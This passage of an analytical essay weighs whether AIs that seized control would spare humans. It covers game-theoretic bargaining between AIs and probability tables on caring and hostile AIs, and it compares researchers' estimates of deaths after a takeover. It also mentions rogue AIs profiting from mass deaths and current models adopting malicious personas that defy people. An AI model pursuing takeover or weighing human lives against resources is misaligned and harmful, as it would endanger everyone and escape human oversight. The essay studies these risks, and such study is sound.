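To see why, imagine that one AI in such an equilibrium switches to talking exactly as an aligned AI would. Alice can ignore the others, so she now does at least as well as with an aligned AI, and she makes the same choice whichever AI switched. In an equilibrium no AI can gain by switching, so the weighted sum of their utilities can't rise. Apart from a constant, that sum is within ε of Alice's utility both before and after the switch. The switch therefore can't raise her utility by more than 2ε, so she must already have been within 2ε of the best result.

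A and B satisfy the theorem's condition more easily than one might expect. The following application is worked out here and does not come from Collina and colleagues. Let *x* be the share of resources that goes to A's project, and let *h* be 1 if humans survive and 0 if they die. A's utility is *x* + *kh* and B's is 1 − *x* − *ch*, so together they make

1 + (*k* − *c*)*h*.

The two projects cancel out like the drug companies' biases. If *k* exceeds *c*, dividing by *k* − *c* gives exactly the utility of a human who cares only about survival, plus a constant. The weights are then very large, which this version of the theorem allows. So if a human were still deciding what to do with the universe, she could learn from A and B how to keep people alive, even though A cares about them only one part in a million and B does not care at all.

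The theorem assumes that AIs affect the world only through what they tell Alice, and the proof needs her to turn good advice into a good decision. A and B are not advising anyone, so even if A became perfectly helpful after a takeover, B could still boil the oceans. The successor that gave A's goals 1% of the weight let humans die when *k* was fifty times *c*, even though the theorem's condition holds exactly in that case.

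In a variant of the model, Alice has a different kind of power because she tries all the AIs and then uses only the one that serves her best. An AI can influence her only if she picks it, so each has a reason to be useful. Humans would not have this choice after a takeover.

Collina and colleagues also tested whether a combination of AIs could match a person's values better than any one of them. They wrote a prompt to stand in for a person's moral views, had a language model rephrase it 100 times, and compared the resulting judgements on 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted combination was much closer to the original than any single version was, and they found the same with film ratings. Combining the versions helped only because their judgements differed from the original's in different ways.

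### How the number of AIs matters

Independence also matters for the hope that at least one of several AIs will care about humans. If each of *n* AIs has an independent chance *p* of caring, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of five AIs independently has a 20% chance of caring slightly about humans, the chance that at least one does is 67%. If they are trained so similarly that they all end up with the same values, the chance stays at 20%. If independent values and shared values are equally likely, the chance is about 44%.

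In the ultimatum games, most models gave much the same answer each time they faced the same set-up, so Araujo and Uhlig cut their planned 100 repetitions to 50. A million copies of one model should therefore probably count as one AI when they bargain. Models from different companies behaved very differently, so they may count as several, although they all learn from much the same human writing.

Having more AIs also makes it more likely that at least one is hostile, meaning that it wants humans to die or suffer as an end in itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each AI independently has a 20% chance of caring about humans, a 5% chance of being hostile and a 75% chance of being indifferent.

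| Number of AIs | At least one cares | At least one is hostile | At least one cares and none is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% | 54% |
| 7 | 79% | 30% | 56% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% | 36% |

In this example, humans do best with seven AIs. Beyond that, another AI is more likely to ruin a good outcome by being hostile than to be the first one that cares. A could still outbid a hostile AI whose hostility was weak enough, so one hostile AI would not necessarily be fatal. Having one caring AI doesn't guarantee human survival either, because that AI still needs a *k* above *c* and must reach an agreement in time.

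An AI can also be dangerous without being hostile. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt points out that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that one of them would benefit from mass deaths, for example from a pandemic. This could happen even in a failed takeover attempt.

### What people expect to happen after a takeover

Several people have estimated how many humans would die if AIs took over. Greenblatt explains his figures in the most detail, though he calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive. That figure includes AIs that don't care about humans but expect aliens or others to compensate them, so it isn't the chance that an AI like A exists. He thinks there is a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough, for reasons that include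 impatience and uncoordinated races. He multiplies 85% by 80% to get a chance of about 70% that the motivation exists and is enough.

He then lowers the 20% to about 15%, because he gives a 30% chance to a large motivation, which would probably overcome most of the obstacles. He also allows that AIs might not want to expand quickly, and ends up with a 15% chance that industrial expansion kills everyone. AIs that actively want to kill people add about 4%, and killings during the takeover add about 5%, which brings his estimate of the chance of extinction within 300 years of a takeover to roughly 25%. On average, he expects about half of the people now alive to die.

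A reader who found the argument reasonable still put the chance of an AI caring "even a little bit" at no more than 10–15%. He assigned 1% to preferences acquired in training, another 1% to trade with humans in other branches of a quantum multiverse, and most of the rest to trade with aliens. He thought that if developers had managed to make an AI care about actual humans, they would probably have avoided a takeover.

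Soares has the same doubt. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he did not take this to mean that anyone now alive would survive. He gave no probability there, and he did not rule out a small future for humans on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. When the host of the podcast *Clearer Thinking* asked him whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, he said yes, if people built it soon with anything like modern methods.

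Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. He thought it was reasonable to lower the chance that an AI cares a little to 50%, but not to 10%, so he disagrees with Soares about whether AIs would care. His own pessimism comes largely from conflict between AIs and from killings during the takeover. He said he had not thought about the question very much because the risk would be unacceptable whether it was 10% or 90%.

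Levin, who replied to Greenblatt's notes on LessWrong in 2026, expects either few deaths or nearly total extermination. Including futures without a takeover, he gives 63% to superintelligence killing fewer than 1% of people and 8% to it killing between 1% and 99%. He gives the other 29% to extinction or a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo. He compares this pattern to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. If AIs take over, he expects about 89% of people to die, on average.

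Levin disagrees with Greenblatt mainly about how people and AIs would behave during a takeover. He thinks people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh human lives against galaxies, because when current models lapse into a deluded or malicious persona, they tend to defy people. If he is right, comparing *k* with *c* may not help much in predicting what an AI would do.

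| Person | Estimate | Main point of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 25% chance of extinction after a takeover | small motivations are likely and usually enough |
| Christiano | about 50% chance that a takeover kills billions | AIs may well care, but conflict could override it |
| Levin | 89% of people die after a takeover, on average | people would fight back, and AIs may be irrational |
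| Greenblatt's reader | at most 10–15% chance of any caring | training is very unlikely to produce it |
| Soares | no figure | the caring would probably be for something other than living people |

These opinions can shift quickly. A commenter under Soares's post first gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover. After thinking about it a bit more, he told another reader that it felt more like a third, and he later lowered it to perhaps 20% in an edit to his comment.

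None of these estimates isolates what happens when AIs bargain. Greenblatt's 20% covers other obstacles as well as races between AIs. His first set of figures therefore gives at most a 17% chance (20% of 85%) that AIs are slightly motivated to save people but a failure to coordinate stops them. Christiano does not say how much of his 50% comes from conflict between AIs. Neither estimates how likely an AI like A is to reach an agreement with one like B in time, or how likely that agreement is to protect humans.
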